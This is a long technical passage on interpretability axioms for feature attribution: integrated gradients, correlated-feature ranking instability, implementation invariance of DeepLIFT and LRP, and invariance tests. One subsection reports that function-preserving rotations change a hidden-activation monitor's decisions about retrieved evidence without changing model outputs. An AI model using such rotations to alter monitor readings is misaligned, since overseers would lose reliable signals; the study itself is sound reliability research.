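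That proviso also affects integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies entirely on the kink, so integrated gradients isn't defined for that path. Lerma and Lucas found a related mistake in the original proof of completeness, which assumed only that the function was continuous and had a slope almost everywhere. Some such functions climb from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so adding up the slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected proof requires a limit on how fast the function can change, which common networks satisfy, and a slope at almost every point of the path.

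Symmetry also does not single out the straight line. It constrains the path only when two features have equal baselines and equal inputs, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. Lerma and Lucas constructed such a method, though they saw no reason to use it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduced a more practical alternative that preserves symmetry while adapting the path to the model to reduce noise. Because its path depends on the model, linearity is not guaranteed.

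Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the attributions unchanged. The path must then have the same shape, apart from stretching, for every input and baseline. Symmetry makes the path straight when every feature goes from 0 to 1, so it must be straight for all other inputs and baselines too.

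They also prove uniqueness without assuming a path method. One version uses proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives 16 and 48, as required, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Another version uses symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if $F$ is never steeper in feature $i$ than $G$ is in feature $j$, then $i$'s score in $F$ per unit change in $i$ can't exceed $j$'s score in $G$ per unit change in $j$.

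| Requirements | Methods compared | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | All methods with a baseline | Averages over monotone paths |
| Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Single monotone paths | Integrated gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | All methods with a baseline | Integrated gradients |
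| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | All methods with a baseline, on smooth functions | Integrated gradients |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry between players | Rules for dividing a game's payoff | Shapley value |

In each of the rows for integrated gradients, the uniqueness result depends mostly on the last requirement, which is also the easiest to reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

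Strengthening the symmetry requirement can lead to a contradiction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* considers a strong form that requires equal scores for symmetric features at every input, even if their values differ. Suppose one function is 1 when $x_1\ge0$ and 0 otherwise, and a second does the same for $x_2$. With a baseline of $(-1,-1)$ and the input $(1,-1)$, dummy and completeness give scores of $(1,0)$ for the first function and $(0,0)$ for the second, so linearity gives $(1,0)$ for their sum. But the sum is symmetric in the two features, so strong symmetry and completeness give $(½,½)$. No method can therefore satisfy dummy, completeness, linearity and strong symmetry together, and a method that satisfies the first three can't always give features equal credit just because they play equal roles in the function.

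### Symmetry in the function and symmetry in the data

Features can also be interchangeable in the data. Suppose two equally accurate thermometers hang in the same room, and we train a model on their readings to predict the heating bill. Swapping the two columns of readings would leave the statistics of the dataset unchanged, but the trained model may still use only the first thermometer's readings. The function is then not symmetric, and the second reading is a dummy, so equal credit would misdescribe the model.

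Common training methods produce this kind of lopsided model. The Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and set the others to zero. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) studies a milder version in gradient-boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The feature that the first tree picks absorbs most of the signal it shares with the others. In an idealized model with correlation $\rho$ between the features, it gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the credit of the others, or about 5 times at $\rho=0.9$. The measured ratios of how often the trees used each feature were much smaller at that correlation, from 1.3 to 2.5 depending on tree depth.

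Which of two interchangeable features a model relies on more is partly a matter of luck. If the data are symmetric in the two features, then for every model that relies more on the first, swapping the features gives a model that relies more on the second and has the same expected error. The whole set of good models therefore has the same symmetry as the data, even if no single model does.

### An impossibility theorem for correlated features

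Caraker and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average absolute Shapley value across a dataset. They want a ranking with three properties:

- It is faithful, which here means that it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attributions give $j$ the higher score.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same whichever model the training procedure happens to produce.
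- It is complete, meaning that it has no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness requirement for attributions, so we will call it decisive.

The only assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which $j$ scores higher than $k$ and another in which $k$ scores higher than $j$. The property is named after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

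The proof is short. A decisive ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. A stable ranking then puts $j$ first for every model. But $k$ scores higher for some model, and a faithful ranking must put $k$ first for that model, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a proof checker.

The logic is almost trivial, since no fixed ranking can match two models that order the features differently. Its practical importance depends on how often real training satisfies the assumption. The features must be similarly important as well as correlated. In loan data from Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much and the order never flipped. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells with a correlation of 0.98 swapped order in 48% of comparisons.

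To find out how common this is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained 20 tree models with different random seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

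They call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models can easily miss a pair that flips only slightly more than 10% of the time. But chance can also raise the count. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has roughly a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and a dataset with many features can contain hundreds of correlated pairs. Such false positives may explain part of the jump to 93%. The 68% is best read as the share of benchmark datasets with at least one doubtful pair, not the share of rankings that are wrong.

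Even one doubtful pair can matter if someone acts on the top of the list. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with correlated income features, 43.2% of rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models supplied the explanation.

None of this shows that the attributions are unfaithful, in that they mispredict interventions. The theorem takes each model's scores as given, and Caraker and colleagues stress that Shapley values can be correct for each model. Retrained models usually compute different functions, so their explanations ought to differ. Stability across retraining, a form of consistency, here conflicts with describing each model accurately.

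### Averaging, and what it gives up

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds and averaging their attributions. Features that are interchangeable in the data then get nearly equal scores, which should be reported as a tie. For features that differ in average importance, averaging more models reduces the random error in the scores and makes their order more reliable. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of flips from 18.7% to 3.7%. Some pairs need more models, such as the two tumour measurements, which still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping only with 50.

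Averaging discards the order within each group of interchangeable features. Caraker and colleagues argue that this loses little of value, because retraining would have shuffled that order anyway. The argument works for someone who wants to know which features matter for predicting the outcome, but not for someone who needs to understand the one model that a bank or hospital is using. If that model uses only the first thermometer, the averaged explanation is consistent but wrong about the model, because it credits both thermometers equally and so implies that a fault in the second would affect the predictions. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own scores next to the average, with a warning that the order may change after retraining.

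## The same explanation for networks that compute the same function

The dummy and symmetry axioms compare features within one function, while implementation invariance compares two networks. If $F$ and $G$ are functionally equivalent, an attribution method $A$ must give them the same scores:

$$F(z)=G(z)\ \text{ for every input } z\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_i(F;x,x')=A_i(G;x,x')$$

for every feature $i$, input $x$ and baseline $x'$.

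Some methods satisfy this requirement automatically because they use only the network's outputs. Examples are the Shapley value and leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time and records how much the output drops. Methods that use the network's internals may not satisfy it. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a method that scores interactions between features using the first layer's weights, although networks that compute the same function can have very different first layers.

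### Why gradients satisfy the axiom

Software computes gradients by working back through the hidden units, so it isn't obvious that they satisfy the axiom. They do because of the chain rule. If the output depends on a hidden unit $h$, and $h$ depends on $x_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}.$$

The earlier network computes $3x_1+2x_2+5$ through the hidden unit $h=6x_1+4x_2$. The slope of $h$ in $x_1$ is 6 and the slope of the output in $h$ is ½, so their product is 3, the same as in the network without $h$. With several hidden units, we add the products along all routes, and the total is always the slope of the function. Integrated gradients and the other path methods use only the function's slopes, so they satisfy the axiom too.

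DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also work backwards, but with different slopes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the standard version of each method amounts to backpropagation with a substitute slope at every nonlinearity $\sigma$. DeepLIFT uses the average slope between the baseline and the input,

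$$\frac{\sigma(z)-\sigma(z')}{z-z'},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the values that enter the unit on the input and on the baseline. LRP uses $\sigma(z)/z$.

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the violation to the chain rule failing for such large steps. The rule does hold in a single chain of one-input units, because the intermediate differences cancel, but it fails when units combine several inputs, because the average slopes then depend on where in the network the inputs are combined.

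### Two networks, one function

Their counterexample uses two small networks:

$$\begin{aligned}A(x_1,x_2)&=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\\ B(x_1,x_2)&=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).\end{aligned}$$

Both networks subtract 1, but network A does it in the last unit and network B in a hidden unit. If $x_1\ge1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)$ are equal, so the outputs are equal. If $x_1<1$, the last ReLU receives a value of zero or less in both networks, so both output 0. The networks are therefore functionally equivalent.

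At the input $(3,1)$ the output is 1, and at the baseline $(0,0)$ it is 0. In network A, the value entering the last ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, while its output rises by 1, so the average slope is ½. DeepLIFT multiplies this slope by each feature's contribution to the rise, 3 and −1, and gets 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. In network B, the value entering the hidden ReLU for $x_1$ rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so the slope is ⅔. The last ReLU has a slope of 1, so the scores are $3\times⅔=2$ for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. DeepLIFT thus divides the effect of the threshold between both features in network A but assigns all of it to $x_1$ in network B.

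Sundararajan and colleagues report the same two pairs of scores for LRP. These scores match a variant that leaves out the bias (the constant −1) when it divides up a unit's relevance. The rule that Ancona and colleagues analyse includes the bias. On networks with only ReLUs, this version of LRP equals gradient times input, because $\sigma(z)/z$ is 1 for an active ReLU, the same as the true slope. It gives $(3,-1)$ for both networks, so it satisfies the axiom here. But it violates completeness, because the scores sum to 2 instead of 1 when the rule assigns the remaining −1 to the bias.

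| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP without biases | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP with biases | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Leave-one-out | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The last row gives the actual effects of setting each feature to zero. Integrated gradients is off by ½ for both features, while DeepLIFT on network B is exactly right for $x_2$ and off by 1 for $x_1$. The axiom requires the two networks to get the same scores, but it doesn't determine which scores are better.

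### Relevance propagation in transformers

The violation persists in current versions of LRP. AttnLRP adapts the method to transformers, the networks behind language models, whose attention layers multiply activations. It splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2,3,4)$, where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which is then split equally, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

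They also built two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks have the same weights and differ only in the order in which they multiply three matrices. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, while AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79. Yet the correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37 for integrated gradients, and for AttnLRP it was 0.07 on one network and −0.07 on the other.

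On film-review sentences classified by the language model BERT, the correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.05 for integrated gradients, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, a variant that treats the attention weights as constants. Both LRP variants also did better than integrated gradients in deletion tests. Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard because it misses redundancy and masking words may make the input unfamiliar to the model. Even so, integrated gradients, which is provably invariant, predicted the effects of removing words less well than the two LRP variants, which come from a family that breaks the axiom.

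One remedy for the violation is canonization, which rewrites a network into a standard equivalent form before explaining it. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) traces some violations to consecutive linear steps, such as a batch-normalization layer (which rescales activations) next to a convolution. Merging the two into one layer removes the difference. You et al. note that existing canonization methods don't cover attention layers and suggest extending them to whole attention blocks.

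### The argument for the axiom

The case that Sundararajan and colleagues make has three premises:

1. An attribution assigns credit for a network's output to its input features.
2. Credit of this kind depends only on how the output varies with the inputs.
3. The outputs of functionally equivalent networks vary with the inputs in exactly the same way.

It follows that functionally equivalent networks should get the same attributions.

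The first premise is a definition that limits the argument to scores for inputs such as pixels and words. The argument doesn't cover scores for hidden units, because a hidden unit in one network may have no counterpart in the other.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Suppose two programs compute "$x_1$ or $x_2$" at the input $(1,1)$. One checks $x_1$ first, finds a 1 and stops, while the other does the same with $x_2$. Many people would say that $x_1$ produced the first program's output and $x_2$ the second's. But the programs agree on all four possible inputs, so changing the inputs can't reveal any difference between them. The premise is true if credit concerns how the output changes with the inputs, and false if it concerns the route the computation took.

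Under the input-output meaning of faithfulness, a method never needs to break the axiom to be faithful. Because the two programs compute the same function, any list of scores predicts the effects of changing the inputs equally well for both. If a method gives them different lists, it could use the better list for both and do at least as well. Satisfying the axiom still doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a method could also use the worse list for both.

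The third premise is true by definition, but only because functional equivalence requires equal outputs on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues add that training may produce either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on the random starting point, and that attributions shouldn't depend on that starting point. In practice, separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function. They may label every test example identically and still assign different probabilities, or disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

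Gradient-based methods don't satisfy a natural extension of the axiom, which would require nearly equal functions to get nearly equal attributions. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000(x_1-x_2))$ to a function changes no output by more than 0.001. But on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where $x_1=x_2$, the added term has a slope of 1 in $x_1$ and −1 in $x_2$, so integrated gradients raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The Shapley values change by at most 0.001, because they depend only on outputs. The axiom as stated doesn't reveal this difference between the methods, because it applies only to functions that are exactly equal.

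### Retraining from a different starting point

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tried to test the axiom on separately trained models. They used four datasets (financial headlines, film-review sentences, full film reviews and short biographies) and four pretrained encoders, networks that turn text into vectors, each with a small classification head on top that chooses the label. They trained each classifier twice, changing only the head's random starting weights, and compared attributions on texts where both versions predicted the same label.

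To measure overlap, they took the top-scoring quarter of the words from each version and divided the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%. They also compared each trained classifier with an "untrained" one, made by replacing the weights in its head with random numbers. The table gives averages over all 16 combinations of dataset and encoder.

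| Method | Trained twice | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The gradient and integrated gradients provably satisfy the axiom, so if two classifiers computed the same function of the features these methods score, the overlap would be 100%. Overlaps of 68% and 56% therefore show that the classifiers compute different functions, although Zafar and colleagues conclude that functionally equivalent models get different explanations. They call the classifiers "almost functionally equivalent" because the vast majority of their predicted labels match, but classifiers with different scores can predict the same label, since it depends only on which class has the highest score.

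For text, gradient-based methods can't take slopes with respect to words, so they take them with respect to the words' embeddings, which are part of the network. Two classifiers could give the same output for every text but embed the words differently, so even exact gradients could rank the words differently. For text, these methods are therefore invariant only to changes after the embeddings.

The comparison with untrained models has a similar weakness. The untrained classifier keeps the trained one's encoder, so the two share most of their computation and a large overlap is less surprising. SHAP still separated the two cases clearly, with 65% against 29%.

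Zafar and colleagues also found that all the methods beat random scores at finding words whose removal changes an untrained classifier's prediction. In one case, changing the prediction required removing only about half as many words with SHAP's ranking as with a random one. A method that tracks the function should beat random scores here, because even an untrained classifier depends more on some words than on others, so this result is not the failure they take it to be. Their advice to report results for untrained models as a reference is still sound, since readers may otherwise credit a good score to what the model learned.

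A follow-up, *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), scored whole sentences instead of words. Compared with word scores, sentence scores agreed more between two trained versions of a model and less between trained and untrained versions. For BERT on full film reviews, the trained and untrained models shared no top sentences in almost half of the cases. If grouping words had merely made all explanations more alike, agreement would have risen in both comparisons.

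These experiments measure how much explanations vary among models that people might treat as interchangeable, but they do not test the axiom. The measurements are still useful, and some developers train models so that their explanations agree more.

### Rewriting the weights exactly

A real test requires networks whose functions are equal by construction. Reparameterization provides them by changing the weights of one network in a way that leaves its function unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the ways to do this. For a network with one hidden layer, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, three are especially important:

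- We can permute the hidden units, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. Nothing changes except the numbering.
- We can rescale a ReLU unit, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged.
- We can rotate the hidden units if no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. Replacing $W_1$ with $RW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2R^{-1}$ changes nothing, because $W_2R^{-1}RW_1=W_2W_1$. Any invertible matrix $R$ works here, and a rotation is one that preserves lengths and angles.

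After a rotation, each hidden unit holds a mixture of the old units' values, so a statement such as "unit 7 responds to place names" may no longer be true of any single unit.

For some architectures, these changes are the only ones that preserve the function. Under known conditions, two tanh networks compute the same function only if permutations and sign changes turn one into the other. ReLU networks can have additional, "hidden" symmetries. Networks A and B are an example, since they have the same layout and differ only in the position of the −1, which no permutation or rescaling can move.

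Permuting units doesn't change DeepLIFT's scores, and neither does rescaling, because the factors of 10 cancel. DeepLIFT violates the axiom only when equivalent networks organize the computation differently.

### Rotations that change a monitor's decisions

In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) used exact rotations to test a measurement of hidden activations. In the retrieval setting studied, a language model answers a question from a document found by a search, and the measurement is meant to indicate whether the document contains the necessary evidence.

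The procedure first finds the main directions in which the activations for the document's words vary, and keeps those with more variance than chance would produce. To estimate chance, it shuffles each hidden coordinate separately across the words, which preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. It then scores how much of the answer's representation lies along the kept directions, and compares the score with a fixed threshold to give a yes or no.

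The shuffling makes the result depend on the coordinates. Suppose there are only two coordinates, the first with a variance of 2 and the second with none. The strongest direction has a variance of 2. Shuffling doesn't change this, so the reference is also 2, and the procedure keeps no direction. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, each has a variance of 1, and the two are perfectly correlated. The strongest direction still has a variance of 2, but shuffling breaks the correlation, and with enough words the reference falls to about 1. The procedure now keeps one direction, although neither the model's function nor the shape of the data has changed.

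Karasan applied five rotations to each of five small language models and tested them on three question-answering datasets, for a total of 75 comparisons. In checks on ten prompts, the rotations didn't change the generated text and changed the output scores by less than one part in ten thousand. The number of retained directions changed for a median of 79% of documents. The yes-or-no decision changed at a median rate of 0.26 (range 0 to 0.44).

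The shuffling is random, so some variation would occur even without rotation. To measure this, Karasan reran the analysis on unrotated models with a new random seed for 1,200 documents. The number of directions changed for 74 documents, and no decision changed. Another check removed a step that standardizes the coordinates. Rotation then changed the number of directions for 1,141 of 1,200 documents even though the variances along the main directions were identical, which isolates the shuffled reference as the cause.

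Some of the changed decisions behind the figure of 0.26 may come from a general shift in the scores, which new thresholds would correct. Karasan set the thresholds on the original models and didn't adjust them after the rotations, which reduced the number of directions four times as often as they raised it. The rotations also reversed the order of two documents for the same question, one with the evidence and one without, at a median rate of 0.10. This rate doesn't depend on the threshold, so the coordinates affect more than the overall level of the scores. The control reran only the analysis, not the training, so it doesn't compare the effect of rotation with that of retraining.

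Karasan also tested two scores that depend only on lengths and angles among the activations. This removed the inconsistency, as rotations changed the scores by less than one part in ten million. Both scores performed about as well as the original. Their median probabilities of ranking a random document with evidence above one without were 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for the original.

This can matter for deployed models too. Karasan points out that some compression methods already insert rotations of a model's coordinates, because they don't change the model's function. An engineer who compressed a model this way could find that a monitor's outputs had changed.

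### Which explanations the axiom should bind

Any explanation of how a network's output depends on its inputs should satisfy implementation invariance. This includes ordinary feature attributions, as well as measurements of hidden activations if people interpret them as facts about the model's behaviour or about a retrieved document, as in Karasan's case.

This requirement should not apply to descriptions of how a network computes its output. "The last unit applies the threshold" is true of network A and false of network B, so a method that gave both networks the same description would be wrong about one of them. If someone uses relevance propagation to score internal components, different scores for the two networks could be correct.

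Explanations should instead be equivariant under rotations and permutations, because these change only the labels, not the computation. If units 7 and 12 trade places, an explanation that referred to unit 7 should now refer to unit 12.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a result that supports this requirement for the last hidden layer. Suppose two models have last hidden layers of the same size, $h$ and $h_*$, and compute their output scores as $\Lambda h$ and $\Lambda_*h_*$. If the scores are equal on every input in some set, and the hidden states and output weights use all the available dimensions, then a single invertible matrix turns $h$ into $h_*$, because the scores determine the hidden state. If the output layers also have biases, the change of coordinates may include a constant shift. They also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal scores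 imply nearly aligned hidden states, with the closeness of the alignment depending on how sensitive the output layer is to changes in the hidden state.

This gives a precise requirement for probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect a property in a model's activations. If a change of coordinates $g$ turns $h$ into $g(h)$, the probe $f$ should become $f\circ g^{-1}$, which first undoes the change. The two models' probes then have different weights but give every input the same score. A linear probe stays linear under this change, but a probe restricted to a few hidden units may need more of them afterward. A researcher who allows only such sparse probes could therefore find a property in one model and miss it in an equivalent one. Lee and Kondor's result covers only the last layer, since models with identical outputs can reach that layer by different computations.

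## Tests that change the input or the model

The reparameterizations above change a network's weights but not its function. Other invariance tests change the input in ways that don't affect the prediction, while responsiveness tests destroy what the network has learned.

### Adding a constant to every input

Image software can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. The choice is arbitrary, and a network can compensate for it exactly. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, used this fact to build a test:

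1. Train a network $f_1$ to classify handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1.
2. Add the same vector $m$ to every image. In the main experiment, $m$ is −1 for every pixel.
3. Copy the network and change the bias of each first-layer unit from $b$ to $b-w\cdot m$, where $w$ is the list of the unit's incoming weights. Call the copy $f_2$.
4. Explain $f_1$ at $x$ and $f_2$ at $x+m$, and compare the heat maps.

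The new bias cancels the shift, because

$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b.$$

Every hidden unit therefore has the same value as before, and $f_2(x+m)=f_1(x)$. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the heat maps should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ give different outputs for the same list of numbers.

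The gradient and guided back-propagation passed. Gradient times input failed because the shift changes the input values, and LRP failed for a similar reason. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a uniform image set to the lowest pixel value in the dataset.

A two-pixel example shows why the baseline matters. Let $f_1=3x_1+2x_2+5$ and let the input be $(1,0)$, a white pixel and a black one. Shifting both pixels by $-1$ changes the input to $(0,-1)$ and the adjusted function is $f_2=3x_1+2x_2+10$. Both outputs are 8. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $(3,0)$ for $f_1$ and $(0,-2)$ for $f_2$. The attributions differ because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. Both are correct, since the white pixel raises the output by 3 relative to a black image and the black pixel lowers it by 2 relative to a white image.

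This suggests the objection that a shifted input should have a shifted baseline. If the baseline moves from $x'$ to $x'+m$, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, as do the gradients along the path between them, so integrated gradients gives identical scores for any constant shift. The darkest-pixel baseline passed the test because it happened to shift with the data.

Kindermans and colleagues made that baseline fail by using an uneven shift. They added a checkerboard to every image, so that no uniform image corresponded to the old black one, and the checkerboard appeared in the heat maps. They also calculated a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. The cat appeared with gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, but not with PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from how pixels vary together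 in the data.

The objection shows that integrated gradients is consistent, since its scores change only when the comparison changes. It doesn't help someone who receives a heat map without knowing how the data were prepared. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalizing the data first would undo these shifts, but not every transformation.

### Scores for invariance and equivariance

Many networks are built to give the same output when the input is rearranged in certain ways. A heartbeat classifier may ignore where in the cycle a recording starts, and a molecule classifier should ignore the order in which a file lists the atoms. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) measures whether explanations respect such symmetries.

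Let $G$ be a finite group of symmetries, meaning a set of transformations that we can combine and undo without leaving the set. Write $gx$ for the input after transformation $g$. A model is invariant if $f(gx)=f(x)$ for every $g$ in $G$ and every input $x$. For an explanation $e(x)$, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{Inv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big(e(gx),\,e(x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Equiv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}s\big(e(gx),\,g\,e(x)\big).$$

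Here $s$ measures similarity. For lists of numbers, it is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they differ only in scale. For lists of yes-or-no answers, it is the share of answers that match. Some groups have far too many symmetries to check them all, so Crabbé and van der Schaar estimate the scores from 50 random symmetries.

Whether an explanation should change when the input is shifted depends on what the explanation describes. If we shift a heartbeat recording, the scores for its time points should shift with it, so feature attributions should be equivariant. A list of the training examples that most influenced the diagnosis should stay the same, and so should a list of concepts that a probe detects in the recording.

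Crabbé and van der Schaar prove when a method must behave correctly on an exactly invariant model:

| Explanation | Correct behaviour | Guaranteed if |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores from gradients or from removing features | Equivariant | Symmetries only rearrange features and leave the baseline unchanged |
| Influential training examples, computed from the loss | Invariant | Always |
| Influential training examples, computed from a hidden layer | Invariant | The layer itself is invariant |
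| Concepts detected in a hidden layer | Invariant | The layer itself is invariant |

The first row follows from the model's invariance. If moving an image never changes the output, brightening a pixel has the same effect as brightening the corresponding pixel after the move, so the slopes move with the image. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the distance from the baseline. That distance moves with the image only if the move leaves the baseline unchanged, as it does with a black image but not with a photograph.

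The restriction to rearrangements also matters. Doubling $x_1$ and halving $x_2$ leaves the product $x_1x_2$ unchanged, but the slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, so it halves, whereas equivariance would require it to double.

The measurements on heartbeats, molecules, 3D shapes, film reviews and images matched the theory. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, which draw their baselines at random, repeatedly failed to be equivariant. In one case, moving a picture of a T-shirt left the predicted probability unchanged but visibly changed the Gradient SHAP heat map. Methods that use hidden layers were reliably invariant only when those layers were themselves invariant.

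These scores also differ from an older measure of stability, the largest change in an explanation when the input is perturbed slightly. On heartbeat data, the correlation between that measure and equivariance ranged from −0.23 to −0.62 across five methods. More stable explanations tended to be more equivariant, but the relationship was loose.

### Averaging over the symmetries

There is a way to make any explanation invariant without touching the model. We compute the explanation for every transformed version of the input and take the average:

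$$e_{\mathrm{inv}}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}e(gx).$$

If we start from a transformed input instead, the same terms appear in a different order, so the average doesn't change. For feature scores, we also have to undo the transformation on each heat map before averaging, which makes the result equivariant. When Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the formula to concept detectors for heartbeats and clothing images, invariance rose steadily with the number of symmetries in the average and became perfect once all of them were included.

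If the model is exactly invariant and the symmetries leave the baseline unchanged, averaging can also make feature scores more faithful. Removing a pixel from $x$ has the same effect as removing the corresponding pixel from $gx$, so all the maps, once we move them back, predict the same effects. Averaging these predictions tends to cancel random mistakes, and the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual predictions.

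Averaging can make an explanation less faithful if the model isn't invariant. An example is the earlier function $f=x_1$, on data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Swapping the features never changes a real input, so the model appears invariant. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the correct scores $(1,0)$. The equivariance score is only ½, because the swapped list $(0,1)$ has a cosine of 0 with the original. Averaging turns the scores into (½, ½) and raises the equivariance score to 1, but this consistency is cosmetic. The explanation is less faithful than before, because half the credit now goes to a feature that the function never uses.

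Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend averaging explanations over equivalent inputs only when the model itself is invariant. They describe the average as an explanation of the whole class of equivalent inputs, not a repaired explanation of a single input. They prefer methods that are invariant by design. For a concept detector, the average is the fraction of equivalent inputs in which it finds the concept.

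### When equal predictions have different reasons

The case for these scores assumes that if a model's predictions are invariant, a faithful explanation must respect the same symmetry. For feature attributions, this follows if the model is invariant on every possible input, including inputs with parts removed, but not if we know only that predictions match on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a network detects cows from three features. A cow on the left sets $x_1=1$, a cow on the right sets $x_2=1$, and grass sets $x_3=1$. The network computes

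$$f=x_1+x_2x_3.$$

Mirroring a photograph swaps $x_1$ and $x_2$. If every photograph in the dataset has grass, the function equals $x_1+x_2$ on all of them, so mirroring never changes a prediction. But the network uses different evidence depending on which side the cow is on. Removing the grass lowers the output from 1 to 0 when the cow is on the right, but changes nothing when it is on the left.

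With a zero baseline, the Shapley values are $(1,0,0)$ for a cow on the left and $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for a cow on the right. Mirroring the first list gives $(0,1,0)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the second, so the equivariance score is about 0.85. A method that always credited only the cow would score 1 and hide the network's dependence on grass.

Most of the networks that Crabbé and van der Schaar tested satisfy the strong condition by construction. Their network for classifying clothing images, for example, applies the same filters at every position, wraps around at the edges and then averages over positions. Other networks are only approximately invariant, and their feature attributions were much less equivariant. In one image classifier, predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their equivariance.

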